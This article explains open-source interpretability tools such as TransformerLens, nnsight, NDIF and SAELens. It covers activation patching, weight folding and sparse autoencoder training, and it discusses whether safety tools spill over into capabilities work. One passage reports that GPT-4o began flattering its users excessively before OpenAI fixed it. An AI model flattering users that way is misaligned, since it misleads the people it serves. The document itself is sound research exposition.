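# Open-source interpretability tools shared by safety and capabilities researchers

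## What the tools do, and what separates safety use from capabilities use

Open-source interpretability tools are programs, trained networks and online services that researchers use to look inside AI models and change what happens there. Most of them serve mechanistic interpretability, a young field that tries to work out what procedures a model learned in training by studying the numbers inside it. Anyone can download or use the tools, and their makers often give AI safety as a reason for building them. The maintainers of SAELens, one of the standard libraries, describe many of its contributors as people who want to protect humanity from the risks of AI. A company that simply wants its models to write better answers can run the same code. Sharing the tools raises the questions of whether the findings researchers make with them build on one another, and whether releasing them speeds up AI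 development in a way that should worry their makers.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer works in two steps. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the residual stream after the last layer. A program then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

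An activation is any vector of numbers that the model computes at one point in processing a token. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. For a text of a thousand tokens, reading the residual stream alone once per layer therefore produces about 147 million numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can print all of these values, but hardly any of them mean anything to a reader.

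Researchers look inside models because inputs and outputs alone don't show how a model reached its answer. A model that answers 42 to "17 + 25" may have added the numbers or memorised the sum. Asking more questions narrows the possibilities, but two different procedures can agree on every question tried so far and differ on the next one. Researchers can also ask the model to explain itself, but its explanation may not describe the calculation that led to the answer.

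Many practical problems with a model can be found and fixed by studying its behaviour alone. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, neither step required analysing the model's activations. Potts still favours long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as situations become more adversarial and the stakes rise.

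### Reading and changing activations

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a chosen point in the model. Whenever the calculation reaches that point, the function receives the activation and can save or replace it.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation during a run to see how this affects the output. If the researcher blanks out an activation and the answer stays the same, the model either did not need that activation for the answer or had a substitute for it.

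Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The capital of Italy is" with Rome. A researcher copies the activation at one layer from the Italian run into the French one. If the model now answers Rome, its answer depends on information about the country that the activation carried.

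Patching shows where information is located in a model, but it does not describe that information in words. Labeling single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, mostly fails to provide this description. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others.

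A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to undo this overlap. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The SAEs that Alibaba's team trained for Qwen3-8B each have a dictionary of about 65,000 directions and use only 50 or 100 of them for any one token. The rewritten activation only approximates the original, so it always loses some information.

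A feature is one direction in an SAE's dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common, often using another language model to do this. The label is a guess based on those passages, and while some features fit a concept neatly, others don't fit any concept that anyone can name.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing one, to change what the model writes. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a model that normally says it has no personal preferences says it likes plundering for treasure after someone turns up a set of "pirate" features. Asking for such an effect in the prompt still often works better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used a better method of labelling features to get much stronger steering from SAEs than earlier work had, but its results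 still fell slightly short of prompting on AxBench, a test that compares ways of putting a given concept into a model's answers.

### Four kinds of infrastructure

Access libraries let a researcher read and change the activations of an existing model. TransformerLens loads more than 9,000 openly available language models and can store, edit, remove or replace their activations as the models run. nnsight does similar work as an extension of PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to program neural networks.

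Training libraries help researchers make new interpretability networks. The main example here is SAELens, which trains SAEs and also loads and analyses SAEs that others have trained.

Released artifacts are the trained networks, not the code that made them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third, because the cost of training a full set keeps much of this research inside industry. Its successor, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family and adds transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation from input to output.

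Hosted services run models or displays on someone else's machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps very large models loaded and runs the experiments that researchers send to it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues present it together with nnsight in *NNsight and NDIF*. Neuronpedia is a website where people can explore SAE features without writing code, as Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertises.

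These kinds of tools differ in how widely they can be used. TransformerLens works on thousands of models, whereas an SAE fits one layer of one model and is of little direct use to someone working on a different model. People without suitable hardware can use a hosted service, but its operator decides which models to offer and can in principle turn a user away, which nobody can do with code or weights that others have already copied.

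### Safety research, capabilities research and a hard case

Safety research is work whose stated aim is to find, understand or prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems. Capabilities research is work whose stated aim is to make AI systems perform better, run faster or cost less. These definitions use stated aims because readers can find them in the paper, whereas nobody knows a paper's effects when it comes out, and people disagree about them for years afterwards. Effects matter more in the end, though, and a stated aim can be vague, mixed or chosen to please an audience. Other people can also use the same method for a different aim.

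An experiment alone may reveal little about whether a tool is being used for safety or capabilities, as work on removing unwanted language mixing shows. Multilingual models sometimes insert a word or sentence of an unwanted language, such as Chinese, into an answer. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to study this fault in five models. They first looked for features that are active on text in one language and quiet on text in all others. The Chinese feature's activation rose over the tokens before the first Chinese token, a change that a reader of the answer cannot see. When they subtracted that feature's direction just before the switch, the model switched less often. Subtracting the English feature's direction made little difference, which is good evidence that the Chinese feature contributes to the switch rather than merely accompanying it.

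The subtraction must be repeated each time the model runs, so the team instead fine-tuned the models on example answers, adding a penalty whenever a feature of the unwanted language was more active than usual for text in another language. In most tests, this cut the share of answers with stray text by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Deng and colleagues' stated aim makes this capabilities research, since they want answers that are easier to read and more useful. But a safety researcher would recognise every step of their procedure. The team found a behaviour that nobody wanted, traced it to something inside the model, confirmed the link with an intervention, trained the behaviour away and checked what else had changed. Their subtraction technique comes from earlier work, including a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse requests, a standard safety topic.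 The same code would work for a safety paper if the feature for Chinese were replaced with one for threats or deceit.

The language case can also have a safety purpose. A supervisor who reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble has good reason to want all of it in a language she knows. *Qwen-Scope*, in which Alibaba's researchers reported the experiment again, presents it among tools for controlling, auditing and improving models, next to a detector of toxic text and a method for producing safety training data. With that wider aim, the experiment falls under both definitions.

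It is also unclear whether removing the mixture makes a model more capable, rather than just more convenient to use. *Qwen-Scope* describes general performance as preserved or slightly improved, but its figures show both small gains and small losses. After the treatment, Qwen3-8B scored 50.1 instead of 52.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lost almost three points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, but gained 2.4 points on a programming test.

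Results are also mixed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that could switch freely between English and Chinese solved more problems on a mathematics test than the same models held to one language. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that English reasoning with key terms left in Korean beat both all-English and all-Korean reasoning in most cases. However, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports large gains, of up to 110 per cent, from forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script. These results may well be compatible, since restricting a model to a script it handles well could help it even if barring it from one of its two strong languages hurts it. All three papers also concern deliberate reasoning, whereas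 Deng and colleagues treated stray text in answers. Applying that treatment to reasoning as well might make the reasoning easier to supervise but the model worse at mathematics.

### How capabilities work can benefit: ideas, code and artifacts

A spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from work or tools made for safety. Spillovers can happen in three ways, which require different precautions.

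In the ideas route, someone reads a published finding and uses it to design a better model. The usual example is induction heads, parts of a transformer's attention that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Potts credits their discovery with improvements in H3 and BASED, two language models that replace much of the transformer's attention with cheaper operations. The strength of this example is open to dispute. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a discussion of H3 on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought that the H3 paper should not shift anyone's opinion much in either direction, beyond the fact that such papers exist. Keeping the software private would not have prevented this use, because designing H3 required only the finding.

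The code route saves engineers time. An engineer who wants to know why a product gives bad answers can record its activations with TransformerLens, or train an SAE for it with SAELens, without having to write the program. The route is hard to measure because the finished model shows no trace of the library used, and companies don't have to mention it. Large laboratories can write their own versions, so free code probably saves small teams proportionally more time.

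Through the artifact route, capabilities researchers use networks that someone else has paid to train. The language-mixing work by Deng and colleagues is a documented case. For the two Gemma models in their study, they used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues had released hoping to make ambitious safety and interpretability research easier. For a model from Meta, they used a similar public set, Llama Scope. They had no suitable public set for Alibaba's own Qwen3 models, so they trained one themselves. The released SAEs saved the team work that it could evidently have done itself. The improvement was also modest. On the larger Gemma model, with the bigger of two training sets, the share of answers with stray Chinese fell from 0.78 to 0.41 per cent.

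## Reading and changing a model's activations with TransformerLens and nnsight

Access libraries are meant to let researchers read and replace activations reliably with little code. Activation patching needs both operations, so one worked example can show what a library must do correctly and how a small mistake can produce a wrong but plausible number.

### One patching experiment, step by step

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate patching in nnsight on Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. The model answers Rome to the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is located in the city of", and Paris when the altered prompt names the Louvre instead. The goal is to find where in the model the information about the landmark is at a given stage of the calculation.

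She first runs the clean prompt and caches its activations in memory. She then runs the altered prompt to get a baseline. In the patched run, she runs the altered prompt again, but a hook at one layer replaces the activation for the last token of "Louvre" with the cached one for the last token of "Colosseum". All later layers compute from the replacement. In the published code, the hook makes the swap after the sixth layer, and the model then outputs "Rome".

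A changed answer is a coarse measure, because many patches shift a model's preference without reversing it. Researchers therefore usually work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before it converts them into probabilities. Here the natural measure is the logit for Rome minus the logit for Paris. The score of a patch says how far it moves this difference from its value on the altered prompt towards its value on the clean one:

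score = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the altered prompt and 2.0 in the patched run. The score is then (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A logit difference of d means that Rome is e^d times as likely as Paris, so Rome is about 20 times as likely on the clean prompt, about a third as likely on the altered one, and about 7 times as likely after the patch.

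A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A score can also fall below 0 if the patch pushes the model the wrong way, or above 1 if it overshoots. Scores from different layers need not add up to 1, because the same information passes through layer after layer and patches at several layers can each score 0.75. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the information is at that layer. The score also becomes unreliable when the two prompts produce similar values. If the clean and altered values are only 0.1 apart, an accidental shift of 0.05 counts as a score of 0.5.

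The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results, for instance when the model stores the same fact in two places. Restoring either place is then enough to recover the answer, but damaging only one does little harm.

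One patch covers one layer and one token, so mapping a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 320 patched runs. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It multiplies the difference between the clean and altered activations by the gradient, which measures how quickly the logit difference changes as each number in an activation changes. This estimates the effect of patching every layer and token from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, though the estimates can be poor where the effect is not proportional to the change in activation.

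The library's task is small but easy to get wrong. It must find the output of the sixth layer, which the model's programmers had no reason to label for outsiders, return the right activations, and insert the replacement before the seventh layer runs. The researcher must also match the tokens correctly, since "Colosseum" and "Louvre" may split into different numbers of them. An error at any of these steps is easy to miss because it rarely stops the program and usually just produces another score between 0 and 1.

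### TransformerLens before version 3.0

Most open language models come with code from Hugging Face, which hosts model weights and publishes Transformers, a library for running them. Each model architecture in the library has its own names for its internal parts. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. A patching script for GPT-2 therefore fails on Llama until someone rewrites it.

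Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, where he had used the company's internal interpretability tool. His library avoided the naming problem by running every model through its own transformer implementation, HookedTransformer, instead of Hugging Face's code. HookedTransformer had a named hook at every point of interest, and the library converted a model's published weights to fit it when a researcher loaded the model. The command `run_with_cache` returned the model's output and its activations, and `run_with_hooks` ran the model with the researcher's own functions attached. The landmark experiment took a few lines of code, which worked on every model the library supported.

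The drawback was that somebody had to translate each new architecture by hand. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this the biggest difficulty in versions 1 and 2. Support for new models fell behind the field, and requests for particular models piled up. Jonah Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, says version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families at release.

Translation also left room for hidden bugs. If the common implementation handled some detail differently from the original code, the researcher was studying a slightly different model and could not tell this from fluent output. A comment on the LessWrong post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives a small example. Researchers had retrained GPT-2 to work without normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before it enters the model's components. The commenter's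 instructions for loading this model into TransformerLens include a manual correction, because the library overwrites a constant, eps, that the removal depends on. Leaving out the correction would have restored normalisation.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead runs Hugging Face's own code. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, wraps that code in an adapter specific to the model's architecture. The adapter records which parts of the code are the embedding (the step that turns tokens into vectors), the attention, the small network, the normalisation and the layers as a whole, and attaches hooks with uniform names to them. Researchers can use the commands they already know on the model as its makers published it.

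Larson says the new system supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release. Bryce Meyer, who designed it, said in a comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding* that version 2 supported 200 models, so the increase is about 45-fold. The number of architectures is a better measure of the work involved, because the model count depends heavily on how many retrained variants people have uploaded, and a single adapter for Llama covers all of Llama's variants. Larson is also developing a tool that would use Anthropic's model Claude to draft new adapters from an architecture's Hugging Face identifier.

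A set of tests compares each adapter's output with that of the underlying Hugging Face model, and the maintainers publish the results in a compatibility table. The main benchmark doesn't yet cover Mamba models, which process text without ordinary attention, because its tests assume a transformer's layout. TransformerLens has 81 separate tests for them, and Larson describes the first versions of their adapters as rough proofs of concept.

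Matching outputs don't show that the bridge's hooks are labelled correctly. The bridge runs the original code, so its outputs should match even if an adapter attaches the label "attention output" to the wrong part. A mislabelled hook corrupts any experiment that uses it, while the model's answers still look right. Researchers who rely on an unusual hook therefore have reason to check it themselves, for instance by changing the activation there and seeing whether later parts of the model respond as expected.

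At release, the bridge also had no settled way to spread a model too big for one processor over several, which the old loading command could do. The old HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, but according to the TransformerLens migration guide, new architectures will only be added to the bridge.

### How weight processing changes the numbers

When HookedTransformer loaded a model, it also by default rewrote the weights into a form easier to analyse, without changing the model's predictions. The most important rewrite, layer-norm folding, takes one line of algebra.

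Layer normalisation, as GPT-2 uses it, subtracts from each number in a vector the mean of all its numbers and then divides by their standard deviation. Call the result x. The model multiplies each number in x by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. It then passes the outcome to a linear step, which multiplies by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since γ⊙x equals x diag(γ), multiplying out the brackets gives:

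(γ⊙x + β)W + b = x(diag(γ)W) + (βW + b)

The right-hand side is again a linear step applied to x, with new weights diag(γ)W and a new bias βW + b. TransformerLens computes these once, when it loads the model, and then no longer needs γ and β. Subtracting the mean can be moved into earlier weights in a similar way, but dividing by the standard deviation cannot, because the standard deviation depends on the input. The project's notes, *Further comments*, argue that it never makes sense to treat the scale and the weights as separate objects, since the model only uses them together.

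A small made-up example shows what changes and what stays the same. Let x = (1, −1), γ = (2, 0.5) and β = (1, 0), and let the linear step have one output with weights (3, 4) and bias 1.

| | Original form | Folded form |
|---|---|---|
| Activation entering the linear step | (3, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Weights | (3, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Bias | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 9 − 2 + 1 = 8 | 6 − 2 + 4 = 8 |
| Output if the activation is set to zero | 1 | 4 |

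The output is 8 in both forms, but a researcher who ranks the inputs by the size of their weights would rank the second input highest in the original form and the first input highest in the folded form. The last row shows a more serious problem because it involves a common intervention. Setting the activation to zero gives an output of 1 in one form and 4 in the other, because zero represents a different state of the model in each.

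The old defaults included two further changes. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual stream anyway, so TransformerLens adjusted everything that writes to the stream to keep its mean at zero. A stream value of (5, 3) became (1, −1), and its length fell from 5.8 to 1.4. Centring the stream leaves predictions unchanged only in models whose normalisation subtracts the mean. Llama and many other recent models use a simpler normalisation that doesn't, so centring would change their predictions. TransformerLens also shifted all the logits for the next token by a common amount to make their average zero. This changes individual logits, such as the one for Rome, but not the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits.

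None of this changes the patching score in the landmark experiment, apart from rounding errors, because the score is a difference between two logits and the experiment swaps one complete activation for another from the same form of the model. Results that depend on the length of an activation, the size of single weights, the raw value of one logit or the effect of setting something to zero may change. Two groups studying GPT-2, one with TransformerLens 2 and the other with nnsight, can therefore report different numbers without either having made a mistake. Similarly, an SAE trained on centred activations needs centred activations as input.

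The processing became optional in version 3.0. The bridge leaves the published weights as they are, and a researcher who wants the old processing has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. It brings TransformerLens into line with tools that use Hugging Face's code directly, which should make new results easier to compare. However, an old analysis moved to the new loader can run without an error and return different values. Readers of a paper now need to know the library's version and processing settings to tell which form of the model the researchers measured.

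### How nnsight runs an experiment

nnsight started from the opposite decision. It leaves the model's code alone and gives the researcher a way to insert her own code between the model's steps. It works with any network written in PyTorch, including image generators, whereas TransformerLens is built for language models.

The researcher opens a tracing context, a block of Python code tied to a prompt. Inside the block, she writes code as if the activations already existed. For the landmark experiment, she gives the model both prompts in one batch and writes a single line that copies the Colosseum activation at the sixth layer into the corresponding place for the Louvre. She doesn't need a separate cache because both prompts pass through the sixth layer at the same time.

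nnsight runs the model only after the researcher's code block is complete, inserting her operations at the right points. This is called deferred execution. To reduce memory use, nnsight then discards all intermediate values except those she has marked with `.save()`.

In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' published design, the library turns the block into an intervention graph. A neural network's calculation can be drawn as a graph of values and the operations that connect them, and the researcher's code forms a second, smaller graph. Links called "getters" carry values from the model's graph into the researcher's, and links called "setters" carry results back. In the landmark experiment, a getter fetches the sixth layer's output, the small graph replaces the Louvre activation with the Colosseum activation, and a setter returns the result to the model.

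The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 is computed first. She needs two runs, which nnsight lets her group into a session so that the second can use values from the first.

An experiment described as a graph can be saved to a file, kept under version control or sent to another computer without the model. However, the code does not behave quite like ordinary Python, and errors can surface far from the line that caused them. nnsight partly addresses this with a trial run on placeholder arrays that have the right shapes but no contents. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents a competing tool, reports that the graph approach was still hard to debug.

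nnsight's own developers have since changed the mechanism. According to the current documentation from NNsight, the library extracts the code in the block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code asks for a layer's output, it waits until the model has computed it and then receives the real array. The package page of NNsight tells users to write their interventions in the order in which the model will reach them. For the person writing an experiment, little else about the basic pattern has changed since the paper.

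### Running large models on NDIF

Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics processor can hold. Few academic groups own enough processors to run it, and those that do still have to split the model across them before starting an experiment.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found signs that such obstacles were holding interpretability back. They reviewed 184 papers that study the insides of openly available models and recorded the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a knowledge test where guessing scores 25 per cent. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The gap may have other causes, since small models are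 also quicker to work with and often sufficient for the research question.

The team's solution is NDIF, which hosts models that a researcher can reach by adding `remote=True` to her tracing block. Her computer holds only an outline of the model, with the shapes of its arrays but none of the weights. nnsight sends the experiment to NDIF, which runs it inside the model and returns the saved values. If the model is spread over many processors, one of them receives the request, passes it on to the others, and gathers the results.

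Many people can use the same copy of a model because an intervention lasts only for one run and doesn't affect other users. Anthropic's internal tool Garcon, which inspired TransformerLens's interface, needs a separate copy of the model for each user because it lets users run arbitrary code on the model. Petals, an earlier public system, spreads a model over volunteers' computers and has to send activations over the network to the researcher and back whenever she wants to change them.

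The team published performance tests with the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The standard task was activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a well-known test set, in which the model must work out which of two people received something. The team compared nnsight, without NDIF, with three other libraries, including TransformerLens, on a machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. All four libraries took between 0.33 and 0.36 seconds to patch Llama-3.1-8B. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model and nnsight took 6.0, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights. TransformerLens was also almost three times as slow at patching GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model. These figures predate TransformerLens 3.0, so they can't be used to judge which library is faster now.

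The comparison between NDIF and one's own machine is less dated, because it depends mainly on where the model is loaded. The team used the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights, and two Llama models. All times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading it oneself | Connecting to it on NDIF | Patching on own machine | Patching on NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
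| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The patching run was slower on NDIF at every model size because the request and results travel over the network. For OPT-66B, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start by having the model already loaded, but each run takes 0.85 seconds longer, so a researcher who keeps the model loaded on her own machine catches up after about 27 runs. She would finish a sweep of 320 patches sooner on her own machine than by sending them to NDIF one at a time. Sending many runs together in one session reduces the delay. The comparison also assumes that she has four H100s to herself, which most of NDIF's intended users lack.

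NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at running a model and returning its final activations. NDIF was much faster at patching, because it changes the activations on the server and needs to return only the result.

Another test simulated 1 to 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at once, each submitting a short prompt and requesting one layer's output. The typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. In the version tested, users shared one copy of the model in memory, and the model processed their queued requests one at a time. The team planned to let several experiments run in the same batch. Real experiments can require far more computation than these requests, so the test shows the best case for delays on a busy day.

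NDIF now runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* lists nodes with Nvidia H200 processors, which are newer than those in the paper's tests, and others with the older A40. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows models including Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and FLUX.1-Schnell, an image generator. Users can also load other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. NDIF's instructions for new users also list DeepSeek-R1 models and several sizes of Llama 3.1.

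Who may use all this is less clear. The same instructions offer a free key and describe all hosted models as open for public use, but according to *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computing resources are reserved for research and teaching by people with an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. Anyone can install the NDIF software on their own machines, but this doesn't help researchers abroad who have none.

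For now, NDIF also provides access only to models whose weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to offer this kind of access to their own models, and argue that they could do so without releasing the weights.

### Choosing between them, and attempts to have both

In November 2025, Dumas described a choice between uniform module names and fidelity to the original model. With TransformerLens, researchers could use the same code on every supported model, at the risk of small differences from the original implementation. nnsight ran the original implementation, but researchers had to handle each architecture's module names themselves.

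Relying on Hugging Face's code carries a risk, because updates to that code can break researchers' scripts. Before version 4.54 of the Transformers library, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple with the activations as its first item, so researchers got used to reading item 0. From version 4.54 on, the layer returned the activation array alone, and item 0 of that array contains only the activations for the first prompt in the batch. Some scripts stopped with an error, while others kept running with the wrong numbers. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The update would not have affected a library with its own implementation.

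Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin wrapper around nnsight that renames the parts of each model to a common scheme while keeping the original code. `model.layers_output[5]` then means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and it always returns the array of activations, even if the layer itself returns a tuple. The paper's abstract gives the number of architecture families as 16, but a later passage gives it as 21. nnterp also includes ready-made versions of common methods, such as steering and the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer to see which token it would predict from there.

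Whenever a researcher loads a model, nnterp runs a few quick tests to check that activations have the expected shapes and that interventions alter the output. It also checks that each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens adds up to 1, and that skipping a layer does not disturb the order of cause and effect. These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it came out. Dumas calls them only sanity checks, and subtle errors can still get through. Access to attention is the most fragile part because it relies on variable names inside Hugging Face's code. Running nnterp experiments on NDIF was still a plan when the paper appeared.

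TransformerLens 3.0 has since added uniform names on top of Hugging Face's code too, which weakens the old reason for choosing between it and nnsight. The kind of update that nnterp was built to catch can now break TransformerLens as well, though a maintainer can fix one adapter for everyone. The remaining difference is mostly in which models each tool suits. TransformerLens suits people who are learning the field or comparing several language models that fit on one processor, and it has many tutorials. nnsight suits people who study unusual networks, or who want to try an experiment on a small model and then run it on a very large one through NDIF.

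TransformerLens and nnsight were originally designed for experiments on modest amounts of text, not for speed. Companies that serve models to the public use specialised programs such as vLLM, an open-source engine that handles many requests at once. Some interpretability teams now build on these programs. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified such a program to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, in a single overnight run. *vLLM-Lens* lets others read and change activations in vLLM.

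The newest of these tools is interp-engine, which Neuronpedia uses to run its website. Lin (2026) announced it on 31 August in *Introducing: interp-engine*. It builds on vLLM and offers 34 hook points with the same names in every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including models with more than one residual stream. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, interp-engine generated a text about 7 times as fast while also reading the model's activations. Both figures come from the tool's maker, and the gap between them suggests that the gain depends heavily on how many requests the engine handles at once.

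vLLM gets much of its speed from running its own rewritten versions of the models, so a tool built on it has the same risk as the old TransformerLens, that the rewritten model may differ from the original in some detail that nobody notices. Lin's team compared the outputs of more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability tools, and published the scripts so others can repeat the comparison. In the process, they found and helped correct several wrong outputs in the other tools.

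## Training a sparse autoencoder or using a released set: SAELens and Gemma Scope

Access libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight return activations as unlabelled numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split these into features that a person can try to interpret, but it must first be trained for the particular model and layer. Researchers can train their own with SAELens or download a trained set such as Gemma Scope. Either way, they need to know how the training works, because its typical faults remain in the finished SAE and rarely show in a feature's label.

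### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and computes a strength for each of the M features in the dictionary, where M is much larger than n. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

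Here f is the list of strengths, W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Many papers, including the one by Lieberum and colleagues, call these learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model itself may use.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible:

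loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty S, which grows as the SAE uses more features, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, and no single feature would have to correspond to anything. Raising λ lowers the L0 and worsens the reconstruction.

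### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The SAEs that researchers first trained on language models in 2023 used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths. The L1 penalty changes smoothly as the weights change, so ordinary training methods can reduce it. But it also makes the strengths of the right features too low, a fault known as shrinkage. If one feature, with a direction of length 1, matches an activation perfectly at strength a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the SAE's strength for that feature and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so if a is 3 and λ is 1, the SAE's strength is 2.5 instead of 3.

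TopK SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the K largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can also choose the L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the method for language models, describes a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

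TopK gives every token the same number of features, although a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term. BatchTopK instead keeps the K × B largest strengths across a batch of B tokens, so tokens get K features on average, but individual tokens can get more or fewer. A token's features then depend on which other tokens are in the batch, which would make it awkward to analyse a single sentence. SAELens therefore saves a finished BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE.

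JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and sets any strength below it to zero, leaving strengths above it unchanged. The number of active features can vary from token to token. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't shrink them. However, a count changes in whole steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move the thresholds. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope based on the values close to the threshold.

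JumpReLU is harder to train. According to SAELens's training guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Google DeepMind's version of the JumpReLU sparsity penalty works well only with a large amount of text, ideally 2 billion tokens or more. Anthropic's smoother version is easier to train but has more settings. The guide now labels L1 and TopK as legacy designs and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes.

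### A training run in SAELens

The guide's sample run trains an L1 SAE on tiny-stories-1L-21M, a one-layer model small enough for a beginner's exercise. The researcher first chooses the model, the location in it from which to take activations, and the SAE's width (number of features). In the sample, the SAE is trained on the output of the model's only MLP, specified by a TransformerLens hook name. Each activation vector there has 1,024 numbers, and the SAE has 16 times as many features, or 16,384.

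The guide advises researchers to switch off TransformerLens's centring when they load the model, so that the SAE fits the original activations.

A wider SAE can draw finer distinctions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a Gemma Scope SAE in which one feature responds to words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and they don't consider it a fault in itself, because both features are easy to recognise. Some users will prefer a single feature for the letter, while others will prefer separate features for each case.

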